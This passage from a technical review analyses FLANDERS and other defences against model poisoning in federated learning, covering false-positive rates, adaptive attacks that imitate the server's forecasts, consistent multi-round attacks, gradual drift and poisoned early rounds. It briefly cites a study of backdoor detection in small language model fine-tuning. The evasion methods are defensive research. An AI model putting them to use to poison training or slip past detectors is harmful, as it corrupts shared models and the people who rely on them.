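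The accuracy results suggest that the attack started early. Gabrielli and colleagues report that the global model's best accuracy for FedAvg under LIE on MNIST was 11% to 12%, barely better than guessing. Two clean rounds would probably have produced a better model. The plot and the tables may come from different runs, however, so it is unclear whether FLANDERS can recover from a poisoned start.

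### Outside tests

There is little independent evidence on FLANDERS. Flower's documentation includes a script for repeating the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments, but Gabrielli contributed that code himself, and it doesn't cover the two CIFAR datasets.

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* comes closest to an outside test. It simulates 100 clients that fine-tune a small language model, some of them on text with backdoor triggers. It reports *AUC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned case higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The detector labelled "Flanders" started fairly high but fell to about 0.55. The paper's own method, which trains several models on different groups of clients and uses disagreement between them to detect poisoning, scored between about 0.75 and 0.9.

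This is only weak evidence against FLANDERS, because backdoors are outside its intended use and the detector in this test is not really FLANDERS. As described, the baseline measures how far recent updates lie from a robust centre and flags a round when the largest distance is unusually high. It doesn't use matrix autoregression or make a forecast for each client. Another passage in the paper mentions "MAR", but expands it as "Model-Activation Representation" instead of matrix autoregression.

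The participation results also suggest that we can learn little about forecasting from this test. A detector that relies on each client's history should improve when clients take part more often. But the "Flanders" baseline settled near 0.55 when clients took part in 20% of rounds on average, and was hardly better, at around 0.55 to 0.6, when they took part in 50%.

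## When does the detector discard honest clients?

FLANDERS ranks each round's updates by anomaly score and keeps the k updates with the lowest scores. The server can discard an honest update because its score is unusually high or because k is too small.

### The cutoff depends on the number of attackers

Gabrielli and colleagues say their filter works without prior knowledge of how many clients are malicious, and they criticise Krum and Bulyan for needing that number. But their experiments set k = m − b, the true number of honest clients. They did this "for a fair comparison" with other defences, and gave FLDetector the same information. The comparison may well be fair, but the experiments don't test the claim, because a real server would have to guess the number of honest clients.

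Suppose the filter ranks updates perfectly, so that every malicious update scores higher than every honest one. If the server removes R of the m updates and b are malicious, then

false-positive rate = max(0, R − b) / (m − b)

The table applies this to 100 clients.

| Malicious clients | Updates removed | Honest updates discarded | False-positive rate | Malicious updates kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
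| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 25% | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 75% | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80% | 0 |

The rows with 80 removals matter because FLANDERS is meant for malicious majorities. With a fixed k, protecting against 80 attackers means removing 80 updates in every round, even when nobody is attacking. But if the server removes only 10 updates when there are 20 attackers, at least 10 of the remaining 90 are malicious, and under the Gaussian noise attack a single one could ruin a plain average.

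When k is exactly m − b, the server accepts one malicious update for every honest update it flags. Under OPT on MNIST with 20% malicious clients, the server flagged about 17 of the 80 honest updates each round and accepted about 17 of the 20 malicious ones. Its false-positive rate was 22%, compared with 20% for flagging at random. On CIFAR-10, the rate under OPT was about 10%.

By the same arithmetic, FLDetector's results in these experiments look worse than its precision suggests. With 80% malicious clients, its precision was about 80%, which means it flagged 16 of the 20 honest clients.

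### What the attack-free results can show

Gabrielli and colleagues also ran every aggregation rule with and without FLANDERS when there were no attackers. They found neither option clearly better, and concluded that the filter sometimes lowers accuracy and sometimes raises it.

However, if k was m − b in these runs too, the filter removed nobody and had no effect on any of the results. Multi-Krum, which keeps the m − b updates most similar to the others, would also have kept everyone. Four of the runs on each dataset would then have been plain FedAvg under different names:

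| Run without attackers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 86% | 63% | 35% | 6% |
| FedAvg with FLANDERS | 83% | 68% | 36% | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | 72% | 65% | 34% | 5% |
| Multi-Krum with FLANDERS | 80% | 64% | 44% | 8% |

On this reading, both the rise from 34% to 44% on CIFAR-10 and the 14-point gap between FedAvg and Multi-Krum on MNIST are noise. Chance would then affect the results much more than the two FedAvg rows alone suggest.

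This is an inference, because neither the paper nor Flower's documentation gives k separately for the attack-free runs. Both give k = m − b as the general setting, and Flower's documentation includes results for b = 0. The code that produced the table would show which k was used. If the inference is right, the paper does not measure false positives in a federation without attackers.

A more informative test would keep k at 80, or whatever value the operator would use, and run the filter on honest clients only. With k at 80, the false-positive rate would be 20% by construction, so the interesting results would be which clients the server discards and whether it discards the same ones every time.

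The experiments with 80% malicious clients suggest that whether a filter keeps discarding the same honest clients matters more than how many updates it discards. When detection was perfect, the server trained on only 20 honest clients per round, yet it usually reached about the same accuracy as with all 100 clients and no attack. Those 20 were a new random group each round, so every client's data still entered the model in about ten of the 50 rounds. A filter that discards the same honest clients in every round would exclude their data from the model.

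### Which honest clients score badly?

The detector may discard an honest client with rare data. The client's history helps if it is unusual in a steady way, but the forecaster uses the same matrix A for every client, and a pattern that only a few clients share has little influence on the fit. In the four-client example, setting k to 2 was enough to discard the honest client with unusual data.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* describes *FLForensics*, a method that finds the culprits after a backdoor attack by measuring each client's contribution to a particular misclassification. Honest clients can look malicious by this measure. If the attacker wants cars classified as birds, the malicious clients' updates push the model towards the label "bird", but so do the updates of honest clients whose photographs are mostly of birds. On CIFAR-10, a version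 that used only the misclassified image flagged ten of the 80 honest clients under two of the three attacks. The full method also measures each client's contribution to the label "bird" on an unrelated input, where honest clients with mostly bird photographs still have a large influence but the attackers don't. It flagged no honest clients on CIFAR-10. This solution doesn't transfer directly to FLANDERS, because an untargeted attack has no single wrong label to trace.

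The detector can also discard honest clients whose data is poor. Gupta and colleagues, who designed MUD-HoG, point out that a client with blurred or noisy images sends updates much like those of an attacker that adds noise. Such clients can still be worth keeping, they add, because a cheap camera may be the only one that records some uncommon kind of object.

An honest client's data can also change abruptly, such as when a hospital replaces its scanner. If the server flags the first update after the change and overwrites it in the history, the next forecast still doesn't reflect the new scanner, so the server may flag the hospital again. The replacement step treats a lasting change in honest data like a repeated attack because both produce a sudden jump followed by consistent behaviour.

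One mistaken flag can cause the server to keep flagging a client, even if the client's behavior has not changed. Suppose a parameter at one client shrinks by 10% each round, from 2.0 to 1.80, 1.62, 1.46 and 1.31, and the forecaster has learned this rate. If the server wrongly flags the 1.80 and puts 2.0 back in the history, it will forecast 1.80 for the next round, and the client's honest 1.62 will differ from the forecast by 0.18. If the server keeps flagging the client and restoring the same old value, the next two differences will be 0.34 and 0.49. Substituting the global model instead avoids this growing error, but it removes the client's distinctive behavior from the history. The server then forecasts something closer to an ordinary client's update, which an unusual client will not match.

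The detector may also discard honest clients that are slow. A client that misses a deadline has no update from that round, so it becomes a cold-start client in the next. If a client instead sends its update a round late, the detector compares that update with a forecast for the later round. In the four-client example, if client 2 had sent its previous update again instead of a new one, its score would have been 0.0482, about 60 times its normal score. The FLANDERS experiments don't test slow clients, because all selected clients respond in time.

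### When the server selects only some clients

If a server selects m of K clients at random in each round, the chance that a selected client also took part in the previous round is m/K. If it selects 20 of 1,000 clients, this chance is 2%. In about two-thirds of rounds, none of the 20 would have taken part in the previous round, so none would have a forecast.

Looking further back helps slowly. The chance that a client took part in at least one of the last w rounds is

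1 − (1 − m/K)ʷ

If the server randomly selects 20 of 1,000 clients each round, a given client has an 18% chance of being selected at least once in ten rounds, and the chance reaches 50% only after 35 rounds. Using a longer history would also require the forecasting model to have a separate pair of coefficient matrices for each additional round.

The cold-start score, the distance from the current global model, disadvantages clients with a lot of data. In the FLANDERS experiments, each client goes through its data once per round in batches of 32, so a client with 3,200 examples would take 100 training steps and one with 320 would take ten. The larger client's model will usually move further from the global model and get a higher score, although that client has more to contribute. A client's model will also tend to move further if the global model performs poorly on its data, because the gradients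 are larger.

Partial selection also makes k harder to set. In their ten-client test on MNIST, Gabrielli and colleagues set k to the number of selected clients minus two, the total number of attackers, with a minimum of 1. But the server often selected only one attacker or none. The table shows the accuracies alongside the false-positive rate that this rule would produce even with a perfect ranking.

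| Clients selected | Updates kept | Chance that a selected client has a forecast | False-positive rate with a perfect ranking | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 10 | 1 | 20% | 39% | 75% |
| 5 of 10 | 3 | 50% | 25% | 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 8 | 100% | 0% | 92% |

When the server selects two clients, it keeps only one, and that client's model becomes the next global model. With non-iid data, this alone could explain much of the lower accuracy. The paper attributes the trend to the share of selected clients and describes FLANDERS as remaining robust, but the test can't separate the effects of fewer clients, missing forecasts and a cutoff that removes too many updates.

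The rule would fail on a larger scale. If 200 of 1,000 clients were malicious and the server selected 20 per round, it would keep only one of the 20 updates. Subtracting the expected number of selected attackers would be more sensible, but the actual number varies from round to round. In an example from the paper's appendix, five of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 20, so it selects one attacker on average. At least one attacker takes part in 68% of rounds. A server that always removed one update would discard an honest one in the other 32%, even if it ranked the updates perfectly.

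### Measured false-positive rates

Zhang and colleagues, who designed FLDetector, reported false-positive rates of 0% to 18% for OPT in 2022. Later tests by others found much higher ones. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (its experiments mostly use 100 clients, 20% of them malicious) reports these rates under three targeted attacks:

| Dataset | Scaling | LIE with a backdoor | Edge |
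| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 4% | 100% | 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14% | 100% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| ImageNet-Fruits (photographs of fruit) | 44% | 91% | 28% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 98% | 99% | 90% |

In the Scaling attack, malicious clients train on images with a trigger. They can also enlarge the resulting updates, but did not do so here. In the Edge attack, they train on mislabelled examples that are unlike the rest of the data.

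Under the LIE attack, FLDetector flagged every honest client and no attackers on the first three datasets. Since FLDetector flags the group with the larger forecast errors, the attackers must have been *more* predictable than the honest clients. This is plausible because LIE bases its updates on an average over several clients, which fluctuates less than any single client's update. These results are another reason to test FLANDERS against a fixed group of attackers.

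SafeFL, the detector proposed in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, comes with a comparison that includes runs without attackers. FLDetector flagged between 32% and 48% of honest clients in these runs:

| Dataset | No attack | Range across six attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 0% to 30% |
| MNIST | 48% | 1% to 35% |
| FEMNIST | 37% | 6% to 17% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 41% | 0% to 26% |
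| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs) | 32% | 14% to 23% |

On every dataset, FLDetector flagged more honest clients when there was no attack than under any of the six attacks. This is probably because its clustering step can find two groups even when every client is honest, and FLDetector then flags one of the groups.

FLAME, which clusters updates within a round, did about as badly, flagging 35% to 44% of honest clients. FLTrust, which compares updates with a model the server trains on its own clean data, flagged 11% to 25%. Four other detectors flagged between 0% and 26%. The version of SafeFL that clusters clients by their models' losses on synthetic data did best, flagging at most 2%.

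These figures need some caution because the published results contain two inconsistencies. The accuracies under attack match the false-positive and false-negative columns only if those columns are swapped, so the ranges above swap them. The results without attacks come directly from the overall accuracy, so the swap doesn't affect them. A second version of SafeFL treats every client with an above-median loss as malicious, so it should flag about half of all clients in every round, but its reported accuracy implies that it flagged only 1% to 8% of honest clients when there was no attack.

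The effect of these false alarms on the final model is also unclear. On Tiny-ImageNet without attackers, accuracy was 41% with FLDetector and 54% with the better version of SafeFL. But on CIFAR-10, FLDetector flagged a third of the clients and still reached 77%, while a detector called DeepSight flagged none and reached 75%. Differences between runs or in how the methods combine updates may affect accuracy as much as the false alarms do.

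### Setting a cutoff without knowing the number of attackers

Gabrielli and colleagues suggest a probability threshold as an alternative to a fixed k, but they don't test it. Calibrating the probabilities would require scores from clients that the server knows to be honest or malicious, or at least from a period without attacks.

A fixed distance threshold would not work as a substitute. On MNIST, honest updates were an average distance of 1.35 from their forecasts in the LIE run, while malicious updates averaged 0.64 in the OPT run. Any threshold high enough to keep a typical honest client in the LIE run would also keep a typical attacker in the OPT run.

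Even a well-calibrated threshold would flag many honest clients over time. If each honest update has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about 39% of honest clients will be flagged at least once in 50 rounds. This does little harm if the server only drops the flagged update, as FLANDERS does, but a server that expels flagged clients would lose more than a third of the honest ones.

**Standard deviations.** A server can instead remove every update whose score is more than λ standard deviations above the mean, as Han and colleagues do in CustodianFL with λ = 0.5. There is a good reason for such a low value. Attackers raise both the mean and the standard deviation, which makes them harder to flag as their number grows. If a share r of clients are malicious and all have the same score D, while honest scores are near zero, then the mean is rD and the standard deviation is D√(r(1−r)). Each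 attacker is therefore

√((1 − r)/r)

standard deviations above the mean, however large D is. So a cutoff of λ can only catch the attackers if r is below 1/(1 + λ²).

| Cutoff λ | Malicious share must be below | Honest updates flagged without an attack, if scores are normally distributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 31% |

This simplified case shows the trade-off between catching large groups of attackers and keeping honest clients in quiet rounds. With ten clients, CustodianFL's default, a true three-sigma cutoff could never flag any of them, because no value in a sample of ten can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations above the mean.

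Han and colleagues prove an upper limit on the false-positive rate that falls rapidly as λ grows, but at their chosen value of 0.5 the limit is 70%, so the proof guarantees little. Instead, CustodianFL protects honest clients by first checking for an attack. If that check raised a false alarm in 7% of rounds without an attack, the server would discard only about 2% of honest updates overall. FLANDERS has no such check, and adding one might help more than improving the forecasts, at least where attacks are rare. But an attack subtle enough to avoid the check would then also avoid the filter.

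With a clustering rule, the number of updates removed depends on the data, but the server still has to decide which group is malicious. SafeFL keeps the largest group, which assumes that most clients are honest. FLDetector avoids that assumption by flagging the group with the larger forecast errors. FLANDERS could use FLDetector's rule and still work when most clients are malicious, which is its main advantage. But FLDetector's results show that this rule can fail, either because the server splits honest clients into groups when there is no attack or because the attackers are more predictable than the honest clients.

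MUD-HoG gives less weight to clients that it considers honest but unreliable, so their data still influence the model. This reduces the harm of a false alarm but also weakens the protection against attackers. In the earlier five-client example, where one attacker sends 1,000, halving the attacker's contribution would reduce the average from 200.8 to 100.8, and the model would still be useless. Lower weights make more sense for updates with moderately high scores, combined with a cap on length or removal of the most extreme updates.

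### Who bears the cost?

Average accuracy can hide the harm from false positives. Suppose three of 100 hospitals treat all the patients with a rare disease, and these patients make up 1% of the test data. If the filter discards those three hospitals' updates in every round, the model may never learn to recognise the disease, but its overall accuracy will fall by at most one percentage point.

The three hospitals would still receive the shared model, but it would work worst for their patients, while clients that send ordinary updates would notice little difference. The hospitals would therefore have the least reason to stay in the federation, and if they left, nobody else could supply the missing data.

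The FLANDERS experiments could not detect this kind of harm because they measure accuracy only on one central test set with a uniform mix of classes. They report neither accuracy for each client nor how often the filter discarded each honest client. An operator could record both measures for every client. A client that the filter rejects in nearly every round is either a persistent attacker or an honest participant with unusual data, and in a consortium of known hospitals, the operator could contact the hospital to investigate.

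## What happens when attackers adapt to the detector?

All four attacks in the main FLANDERS experiments predate the filter, so none was designed to evade a forecaster. An *adaptive* attacker knows which defence the server runs and chooses its updates to get past it. Gabrielli and colleagues tested one such attacker and found that when it knew which parameters the server examines, models trained with FLANDERS did worse than models trained without it.

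### Imitating the forecast

The test used 20 clients and lasted 20 rounds. The malicious clients sent values that resembled the server's forecast instead of honestly trained ones. Such values get good anomaly scores but lower the global model's accuracy if the server averages them in.

In one version, the attacker did not know which 500 parameters the server had sampled and guessed that they were in the network's last layer. In the other, it knew the exact list. The table gives the global model's accuracy.

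| Aggregation | MNIST, guessing | Fashion-MNIST, guessing | CIFAR-10, guessing | MNIST, knowing | Fashion-MNIST, knowing | CIFAR-10, knowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 84% | 68% | 45% | 78% | 68% | 25% |
| FedAvg with FLANDERS | 82% | 67% | 43% | 65% | 61% | 10% |
| Multi-Krum | 87% | 72% | 41% | 86% | 68% | 23% |
| Multi-Krum with FLANDERS | 90% | 72% | 47% | 73% | 60% | 10% |

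When the attacker had to guess, Multi-Krum with FLANDERS did best on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tied with plain Multi-Krum on Fashion-MNIST. This is weak evidence for the filter because the attack seems to have done little harm. Unprotected FedAvg reached 84% on MNIST, close to its 86% without attackers in the main experiments, although the proper comparison would be an attack-free run with 20 clients, which the paper doesn't include. The filter also had little chance of detecting the tampering, since only about ten of the 500 sampled parameters would lie in the last layer of the MNIST network.

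When the attacker knew the list, adding FLANDERS lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by 7 to 15 points. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model was no better than random guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, FedAvg without FLANDERS reached 68% accuracy in both versions, so the extra damage there appeared only when the server used FLANDERS.

Gabrielli and colleagues explain that the malicious values got lower anomaly scores than honest ones because they were closer to the forecast. Plain FedAvg dilutes the malicious values among more numerous honest ones. Under plain Multi-Krum, honest updates probably still have more and closer neighbours than the five malicious ones.

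The attacker didn't need to see any honest client's update. It could approximate the server's forecasts well enough by fitting the forecasting model only to the clients it controlled.

The test is small, with 20 clients and one attack strategy. Gabrielli and colleagues give the malicious share as 0.2 but count five malicious clients, which is 25%. They report no precision or recall, so it is unclear how many malicious updates got through. If the server kept 15 updates, including all five malicious ones, the malicious share of the average would have risen only from 25% to 33%, which seems too little to explain the collapse on CIFAR-10. Malicious values that the server accepts also stay in its history, so the damage may have built up from round to round.

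No adaptive test covers a malicious majority, the case where FLANDERS has the most to offer. With 80 malicious clients out of 100, the server keeps the 20 updates with the lowest scores. If the malicious clients all sent updates close to their forecasts, those 20 could all be malicious, whereas plain FedAvg would at least include the 20 honest clients.

### Why predictable updates win

FLANDERS ranks updates by how predictable they are. An attacker can choose to send a predictable update, but an honest client has to report whatever the model learned from its data, including anything unexpected.

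In the earlier four-client example, the server's forecast for the malicious client was (0.90, 1.80). If the client had sent exactly that, its score would have been 0, the best of the four. With k = 3, the server would have discarded client 3, the honest client with unusual data, whose score was 0.0697. The average would have been (0.93, 1.77) instead of (0.83, 1.86). The malicious update here is a reasonable model, and the harm comes from losing client 3's data.

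How much harm the malicious update itself can do depends on the quality of the forecast. Suppose an honest update h lies at a distance e from its forecast f. A malicious client that sends f has replaced the honest update with one that is e away from it. If the server accepts anything within a distance e of the forecast, the malicious update u can be further away, up to

‖u − h‖ ≤ ‖u − f‖ + ‖f − h‖ ≤ 2e

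The more accurate the forecasts, the less damage this attacker can do through the parameters that the server examines, and perfect forecasts would allow none. The large angles between honest updates and their forecasts in the cosine test suggest that FLANDERS's forecasts may be closer to poor than to perfect. Better forecasts would therefore help against adaptive attackers even if they didn't improve the main results, where detection was already nearly perfect.

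An obvious fix is to flag updates that are *too* close to their forecasts. On MNIST, honest updates were on average 0.5 to 1.4 away from their forecasts, so a distance near zero would be suspicious. Gabrielli and colleagues do not test this fix. It would catch exact copies of the forecast, but an attacker could respond by aiming for a distance typical of honest updates.

### Keeping the sampled parameters secret

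Protection against this attacker depends on keeping the list of sampled parameters secret. Gabrielli and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to know the list. That assumption is reasonable for most outsiders, but an insider might have access to the list, and the partial masking discussed earlier would reveal it to every client. The server also draws the sample only once, so attackers have all of training to infer it, and each new global model gives them some information about which updates the server accepted.

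Checking every parameter would make secrecy unnecessary. *How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), which proposes a similar method, describes this as too computationally demanding for networks with tens of millions of parameters, though the shortcut for ridge regression described earlier would reduce the computation. Every attacker would then know what the server examines, as in the version of the test where FLANDERS did harm, but would at least have to keep every parameter close to the forecast.

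The server could instead draw a new sample every round, after the clients have sent their updates, so knowing an old sample would not help an attacker. The forecaster needs past values of the newly drawn parameters, so the server would have to store complete updates. For the MNIST network, with 100 clients and two rounds of history, that is about 27 million numbers, or roughly 110 megabytes at single precision. The server would also have to fit new coefficients every round, which FLANDERS can already do.

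A subtler problem with redrawing is that the stored history may already contain altered values. Suppose an attacker alters 0.1% of the parameters. A random sample of 500 parameters will miss all the altered ones about 61% of the time, while five independent samples will all miss them only 8% of the time, so redrawing makes the server more likely to sample one eventually. But if the first sample misses them, the server may accept the update and store it as honest. When a later sample includes them, the forecast will start from the altered values, and an attacker that keeps sending those values will look normal. Redrawing therefore works best against tampering that is new or keeps changing.

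### FLDetector's adaptive test

Zhang and colleagues, who designed FLDetector, also tested an attacker that knows about the detector. The attacker uses a weight λ to balance its original goal against staying close to FLDetector's forecast. At λ = 1 it ignores the detector, and lower values give more weight to evasion. The attacker has to estimate the Hessian from its own data because it doesn't have the server's estimate.

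As λ fell, FLDetector classified fewer clients correctly, but the attack's success rate stayed low. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to updates doing less damage when they stay close to the forecast. Their explanation fits the argument above if FLDetector's forecasts are fairly accurate.

The evidence covers one attack, a backdoor on CIFAR-10, with 28 of 100 clients malicious and the median as the aggregation rule. The original backdoor worked on 91% of triggered images when the server used the median without FLDetector, so the median alone does not explain the low success rate. But there is no result for the adapted attack without FLDetector, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the attacker weakening its own attack and how much came from the detector. An untargeted attack may be easier to keep near the forecast than a backdoor, because it only has to make the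 model worse rather than teach it something specific.

### Attacks that stay consistent across rounds

FLDetector did much worse against an attack that doesn't imitate its forecast. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong start by observing that earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out, because a malicious update can push a parameter in the opposite direction from the round before. With OPT, they found such reversals in over 40% of parameters in roughly the last 1,500 rounds of training.

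The PoisonedFL attack keeps pushing the model in the same direction throughout training, but pushes less hard when recent global models suggest that the server is filtering it out. The attacker sees only the global models that the server sends to every client, and does not know the honest clients' updates or which defence the server uses. In the main experiments, the attacker added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, so about 17% of all clients were malicious.

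FLDetector classified every malicious client as honest on all five datasets. It flags clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, and the malicious clients' updates were consistent. The table gives the share of test examples that the final model got wrong. After FLDetector removes the clients it flags, the server retrains with the median, so the median alone is a useful comparison.

| Dataset | FLDetector, no attack | Median alone, PoisonedFL | FLDetector, PoisonedFL |
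| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 4.7% | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20.6% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 16.7% | 70.5% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| FEMNIST | 30.0% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

FLDetector did much worse than the median on Purchase, probably because it removed honest clients as well as missing the attackers, which would have increased the attackers' share of the federation. If it had missed the attackers but removed nobody, its results should have been about the same as the median's.

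The same may have happened under Min-Max, which doesn't adapt to the detector but had access to all honest updates in these experiments. With FLDetector instead of the median alone, the error rose from 8.5% to 95.2% on MNIST and from 54.6% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10. Under OPT, by contrast, FLDetector kept the error at its attack-free level on both datasets. A detector that removes the wrong clients can therefore leave the error higher than it would have been under the same attack without the detector.

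Xie, Fang and Gong did not test PoisonedFL against FLANDERS, and it is hard to predict how FLANDERS would do. The server selected only 10% of clients per round in their main experiments, so FLANDERS would have had no forecast for about 90% of the selected clients. It would have scored them by their distance from the global model, and PoisonedFL adjusts the size of its updates. With full participation, much would depend on whether the first malicious updates went undetected. If they did, later ones would resemble the client's history, but if the server flagged and replaced them, later ones would still differ from the forecast.

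The attack is also designed for large, open federations. Xie, Fang and Gong acknowledge it is harder to carry out against a small group of verified banks or hospitals, the setting Gabrielli and colleagues recommend for FLANDERS.

### Gradual drift

A forecaster based on recent updates limits how far a client can move in one round, but not necessarily how far it can move in total. Suppose the server expects each client to repeat its last value and tolerates a difference of 0.1. A client that starts at 1.0 and drifts by 0.09 per round never exceeds the tolerance, because each accepted value becomes the next forecast. After 50 rounds it has reached 5.5.

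No experiment on FLANDERS tests attackers who adapt to it. The closest evidence comes from Xie, Fang and Gong's tests of a defence that shortens every update to at most the average length of the honest ones, so that no single malicious update can be unusually large. The PoisonedFL attack still raised the error on MNIST from 2% to 90%. On Purchase, it moved the global model more than ten times as far from its starting point as any of the seven other attacks did.

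The MNIST models in those tests trained for 6,000 rounds, compared with 50 in the main FLANDERS experiments and 20 in the adaptive one. Slow attacks would have had little time to work in such short runs, so the FLANDERS results are weak evidence that it can stop them. MUD-HoG's running totals are better suited to detecting slow attacks.

### A poisoned start

The forecaster is most vulnerable in the first rounds, before it has any reliable history. The robust aggregation rule that Gabrielli and colleagues suggest for round 1 can protect the global model, but it does not clean the history.

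For example, suppose four honest clients send 1.0 in round 1 and 0.8 in round 2, while a fifth sends 5 both times. The median keeps the global model at 1.0 after round 1. But if the server then forecasts that each client will repeat its last value, the malicious client's error in round 2 is 0 and each honest client's is 0.2. With k = 4, the server discards an honest client and averages the other four updates, which gives 1.85 instead of 0.8. The malicious update stays in the history because the server never flagged it, so a short history window does not solve the problem.

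Krum and Bulyan select whole updates, so a server that used one of them in round 1 could treat the rejected updates as flagged and replace them before making its first forecast. This improvement would take little extra work, but it would still require an honest majority in that round.

*GShield* (2025), a defence against targeted data poisoning, assumes that no client is malicious during an initial phase. It learns what normal updates look like in this phase and compares later ones with that baseline. The assumption is reasonable if a consortium can start with a few carefully checked members. In an open federation, an attacker could be present from the beginning. FLDetector's restart can undo early poisoning, but only if FLDetector flags the right clients.

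### Proposed replies and their evidence

Xie, Fang and Gong tried to stop their own attack with two new detectors that look for excessive consistency. One flags clients whose updates keep pushing parameters in the same direction, and the other flags clients whose updates are unusually similar to each other over several rounds. Both detected the original attack accurately on CIFAR-10, but they failed after the attackers added some randomness to their updates, and the models were again close to random guessing. A third defence, which limits how far the global model can move in total, reduced the error on Purchase but left it high.

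Tabassum and Wu's STAR-FL checks both a client's consistency over time and its similarity to other clients. An attacker that passes one check may fail the other, but this helps only if failing one check is enough to remove a client. The paper's text and pseudocode disagree on whether it is. The experiments include an adaptive attack, but all the attacks are backdoors, and the threat model assumes the attacker knows nothing about the server. Such an attacker is quite different from one that can imitate the forecast.

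**Reputation.** *FLARE* reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Against an adaptive attack, it scored 0.92 on MNIST and 0.79 on CIFAR-10. Against LIE, which does not adapt to the detector, it scored 0.86 on MNIST and only 0.29 on CIFAR-10. The adaptive attack was therefore easier to detect than LIE, so good results against it are limited evidence of robustness to adaptation in general.

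FL-LTD, the detector that tracks reported losses, keeps a flagged client's weight low for several rounds so that the client can't regain influence by behaving well for one round. But the server already reduces the client's weight as soon as it flags the client, so this memory of past flags helps only against later harmful updates that the loss check misses. Bhaskar and colleagues report no accuracy without the memory, so their five-client test doesn't show how much it contributes.

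*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) also concludes from attacks like PoisonedFL that defences need memory and must adapt. It adds that malicious clients can disconnect and return with a new strategy. FLANDERS would treat any that return under new identities as cold-start clients.

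## How does forecasting compare with defences that check similarity between clients?

Most defences against model poisoning keep no history. They compare the updates that arrive in one round and rely on those that resemble each other. When attackers are a minority, the best of these defences do at least as well as FLANDERS combined with plain averaging. A coordinated majority defeats nearly all of them. FLANDERS withstood such majorities in its published tests, but it depends on the server's history starting out clean instead of on an honest majority.

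The simplest similarity-based defences treat each parameter separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. With 100 clients it tolerates up to 49 attackers, because the result still lies within the range of the honest values. The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest, so it is safe only while attackers make up no more than that share of clients.

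### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates. As a formula, the score described earlier is

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the m − b − 2 updates uⱼ closest to uᵢ

Multi-Krum averages the k lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping only the best one. The table shows the scores for the first five-client example, in which a malicious client sent 1,000. If the server allows for one attacker, each score covers two neighbours.

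| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 (both clients) | 1.0 and either 0.9 or 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 and 1.0 | About 2 million |

Krum returns 1.0, and so does Multi-Krum with k = 4.

Krum needs at least 2b + 3 clients to tolerate b attackers, so with 100 clients it tolerates at most 48. At that limit, it scores each update by its distance to its 50 nearest neighbours. A malicious update has only 47 fellow attackers, so to score well it must also lie close to at least three honest updates. With 50 attackers, the score covers 48 neighbours, and all of them can be malicious. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that counts one more neighbour and tolerates any number of attackers below half, which is 49 here.

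Krum's proof also requires honest clients to agree closely. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives this condition, which in the notation used here is

‖g‖ > κσ, with κ² = 2 [m − b + (b(m − b − 2) + b²(m − b − 1)) / (m − 2b − 2)]

Here g is the expected honest gradient and σ is the typical distance of one client's gradient from it. With 100 clients, κ is 36 for 20 attackers and 346 for 48, so the proof covers 48 attackers only if the length of g is hundreds of times σ. The condition becomes harder to meet as training converges, because gradients shrink while the noise from random batches remains. Krum may still work when the condition fails, but the proof no longer applies.

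Multi-Krum usually performs better than Krum in practice, but for years there was no proven bound on how far its result could lie from the average of the honest clients' updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz et al., 2026) proved the first such bounds, which are never worse than those for Krum.

### Bulyan and DnC

A distance between whole updates can hide a large change to a single parameter. If two honest updates to the MNIST network differ by 0.01 in each of its 136,074 parameters, their squared distance is 13.6. An attacker could shift one parameter by 3.7 and add only about the same amount to its own squared distance from other updates.

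*Bulyan* addresses this by adding a check on each parameter. It applies Krum repeatedly to select m − 2b updates. For each parameter, it then averages the m − 4b selected values closest to their median. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, it selects 60 updates and averages 20 values per parameter. Bulyan requires m ≥ 4b + 3, so it can handle at most 24 attackers among 100 clients. With 25, there would be no values left to average.

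*DnC* (divide-and-conquer) looks for a direction in which the updates vary unusually much. It samples some of the parameters, subtracts the average update ū and finds the direction v of greatest variation. Each update then gets the score

(v · (uᵢ − ū))²

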